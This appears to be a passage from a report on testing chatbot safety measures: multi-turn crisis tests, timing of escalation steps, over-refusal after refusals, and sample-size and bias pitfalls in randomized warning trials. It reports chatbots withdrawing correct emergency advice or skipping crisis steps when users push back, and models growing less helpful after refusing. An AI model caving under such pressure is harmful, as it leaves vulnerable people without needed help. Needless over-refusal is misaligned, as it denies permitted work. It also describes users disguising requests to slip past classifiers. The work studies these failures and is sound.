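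A tester can measure how much a user's reaction matters by copying a conversation at the point of refusal and continuing each copy differently. Mock and colleagues did this with scenarios written by clinicians. In one copy the teenager accepted the chatbot's limit, and in another the teenager used emotional pressure to keep asking. Without the safety prompt, pressure raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse and 11.8 for mental health diagnoses. With the prompt, the increases were 4.0 and 9.9 points. The teenager's reaction is the likely cause, because the copies were identical up to the refusal.

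Their headline failure rates, 43.3% without the prompt and 24.9% with it, are easy to misread because a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario, and each scenario had about nine versions. A chatbot with an independent 5% chance of failing in each version would get a failure rate of about 37%.

Tests with a user in crisis should check whether the model backs down when the user resists help. *SIM-UT* (2026), which tested medical chatbots on WhatsApp, describes one that correctly told a user to seek emergency care, then withdrew the advice when the user played down the symptom without adding new facts. Mock and colleagues found a similar pattern in the reasoning that some models write before they reply. When a model noticed a risk but decided to skip or delay a necessary step, the reason was almost always that the teenage user had refused help.

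Replies often failed even when the model noticed the risk. The failure rate was 66% when the model missed the risk in its reasoning, 58% when it noticed the risk but did not plan every necessary step, and 14% when it planned them all. Some of the drop to 14% may be because the models planned better in easier cases, but it is still a reason to tell a model exactly what to do in a crisis as well as what to look out for.

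If a ladder uses memories of earlier chats, the tests have to cover more than one conversation. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated 1,584 people and introduced a mental health crisis after 30 sessions. In one version the person never mentioned the crisis again, which tested whether the chatbot would assume without evidence that they had recovered. In a similar test for a ladder, a user whose last chat ended because they threatened a colleague would return and ask for that colleague's address.

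A grid helps a designer avoid testing only the cases that come to mind. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) combined five psychological vulnerabilities with six conversational aims to get 30 simulated users. For a ladder, the four users in the table could each make six kinds of request in seven languages, which gives 168 combinations. Each combination needs several runs, because a model can reply differently each time. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a mental health test with users written by clinicians and plans five conversations per user.

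A model can pass every test conversation and still fail in use. Anthropic's test on influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If a model passed all 160, its true failure rate could still be almost 2%, and higher if conversations from the same scenario tend to have the same result. On a service with 100,000 such conversations a year, 2% would be 2,000 failures.

Simulated users are also too easy to please. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that they disclose more than real users, give more positive feedback and are satisfied sooner, so tests that rely on them may overestimate how well a chatbot performs. A failure with a simulated user is therefore more informative than a pass. Testing with real conversations can partly make up for this. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) starts from ChatGPT conversations in which the first reply was fine and a later one broke a rule.

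### What to measure

The first measure is the share of conversations in which the model gives at least one harmful answer. Testers have to score every reply, because SafeMT found that the same query could succeed in the second and eighth rounds of a conversation but fail in the fourth and sixth. Partial help should also count as harmful, as it does in Anthropic's influence operations test.

The second measure is timing. Before the test, reviewers mark the message at which each step should come. The company then counts early and late steps separately, because they can cancel out in an average. For example, a system that ends half its chats two messages too early and the other half two messages too late has an average error of zero. Early steps mostly hurt harmless users, while late ones give a persistent user more attempts. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on this kind of timing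 because it tends to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in the conversation.

The third test is whether the model recovers after a change of subject. The tester asks the same harmless question in a new chat and in one where the model has just refused something, then compares the answers. Models can also become less helpful simply because a chat is long. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, DeepSeek-R1's rate of full answers fell from 70% to 56% over 20 prompts. The tester therefore also needs a chat of equal length without a refusal. If a user who stops asking for help tracking an ex-partner then gets worse help with a CV, the ladder is still penalising them after they have complied.

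The company should also report each measure by language and user group. Anthropic tests in seven languages, but the 99.53% for Fable 5.1 is an overall figure. If each language had the same number of prompts, the model could give no harmful responses in six languages and still give them to 3.3% of the prompts in the seventh. People who swear casually, write in a dialect or describe abuse they have suffered may also get more warnings than others for equally harmless requests. Testers can write one request in several styles and compare the model's steps in response.

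In a crisis, a model needs to support the user as well as avoid harmful replies. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) scores each reply in 20-turn conversations for harmful and protective behaviour, and notes that a conversation without harmful behaviour may still offer inadequate support. People also need to check automatic scores. Mock and colleagues' automatic judge matched the majority of clinicians 91% of the time, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied at all. Agreement on the quality of the reply was only 0.66, where 1 is perfect.

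### A randomised test after release

The company can't learn from simulated users whether a warning changes what real people do, so it needs the trial suggested earlier, which warns only a random half of the people who make a harmful request. The trial should exclude anyone in crisis and anyone whose request is serious enough to skip the warning. Like the Roblox experiments, it should randomize by person rather than by account.

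The size of the test depends on the effect it needs to detect. If p₁ is the reoffence rate without the warning and p₂ the rate with it, the number of users needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the warning does nothing. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Suppose the warning achieves what the longer Roblox suspension did and lowers reoffending from 27% to 25.2%:

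n = 7.84 × (0.1971 + 0.1885) ÷ 0.018² ≈ 9,300

The company therefore needs roughly 9,000 users per group. If 500 people a day make a first harmful request, it can enrol both groups in a little over five weeks, and then has to follow the last of them for as long as the first. Other effects need very different numbers:

| Reoffence rate without a warning | With a warning | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
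| 27% | 21.6% | 1,000 |
| 27% | 25.2% | 9,300 |
| 27% | 26.1% | 38,000 |
| 2.7% | 2.52% | 123,000 |

Halving the effect means a test needs about four times as many users. If half of the warnings go to a spam folder, a fall of 1.8 points shrinks to 0.9, and the company needs 38,000 users per group instead of 9,300.

Adjusting for users' earlier conduct can make the test more precise. Gleason and colleagues adjusted for what each person had done in the week before the experiment. In their first experiment, this removed 83% of the variance in the number of sanctions per person. For that outcome, the adjustment improved precision as much as having almost six times as many users would. It helps less with new users, who have no history.

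Gleason and colleagues also suggest choosing the suspension that reduces reoffending most without lowering engagement by more than a fixed amount. For a chatbot, total use is a poor measure of engagement, because it also falls when someone stops spending an hour a day insulting the model, which is an improvement. The number of harmless conversations is a better measure, because a fall would show that the warning is driving away people who did nothing wrong.

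### How a useless warning can look effective

Without a comparison group, even a warning that does nothing will seem to work. People get warnings when their behaviour is unusually bad, and afterwards it tends to return to its normal level (regression to the mean).

Suppose a service has 9,000 users, and 8,000 of them have a 5% chance of abusing the model in any month, usually after a bad day. The other 1,000 have a 50% chance. The company warns everyone who is abusive in March, and the warning has no effect on anybody:

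| | Users | Abusive in March, and warned | Abusive again in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional abusers | 8,000 | 400 | 20 |
| Habitual abusers | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Total | 9,000 | 900 | 270 |

The number of abusive people in the warned group falls by 70%, from 900 to 270. But 630 of the users who behaved well in March are abusive in April, of whom 380 are occasional abusers and 250 are habitual ones, so the service as a whole still has 900 abusive users.

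If the company had warned a random 450 of the 900, about 135 people in each half would have been abusive again in April, so the comparison would have shown no effect from the warning. An effective warning might reduce the number in the warned half to 120. The company could then correctly claim an 11% reduction, rather than the 73% it would get by comparing March with April.

### Outcomes that mislead

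Random assignment doesn't help if the company measures the wrong thing. Suppose each group has 1,000 users, and 270 of the unwarned ones reoffend. The warning changes nobody's conduct, but it annoys 100 people so much that they leave:

| Who leaves after the warning | Reoffenders left | Share of all 1,000 | Share of the 900 who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical mix of users | 243 | 24.3% | 27% |
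| Only people who would not have reoffended | 270 | 27% | 30% |
| Only people who would have reoffended | 170 | 17% | 18.9% |

In the first row, 27 potential reoffenders left, which makes the warning seem to have worked when reoffence is measured as a share of all 1,000. In the second, the warning's only effect was to drive away harmless customers, but it looks harmful when reoffence is measured as a share of those who stayed. The company should count everyone in the group it assigned them to, and report departures next to the reoffence rate.

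The company should describe the result in the third row as fewer violations on its service, not as less harm. People who wanted harmful help may have taken their requests to another model, as some file-sharers moved to unmonitored sources, and the company can't track them there.

Some users stay and hide their purpose. Suppose 270 people in each group keep seeking harmful help, and the classifier catches 90% of those who ask openly, or 243 people in the unwarned group. If warned users learn to disguise their requests, and the classifier catches only 60% of them, it records 162. Reoffending appears to have fallen by a third, but the same number of people are still trying, and the model may be helping more of them. To detect this, reviewers who don't know which users were warned can read a random sample of unflagged conversations from both groups and count the harmful answers.
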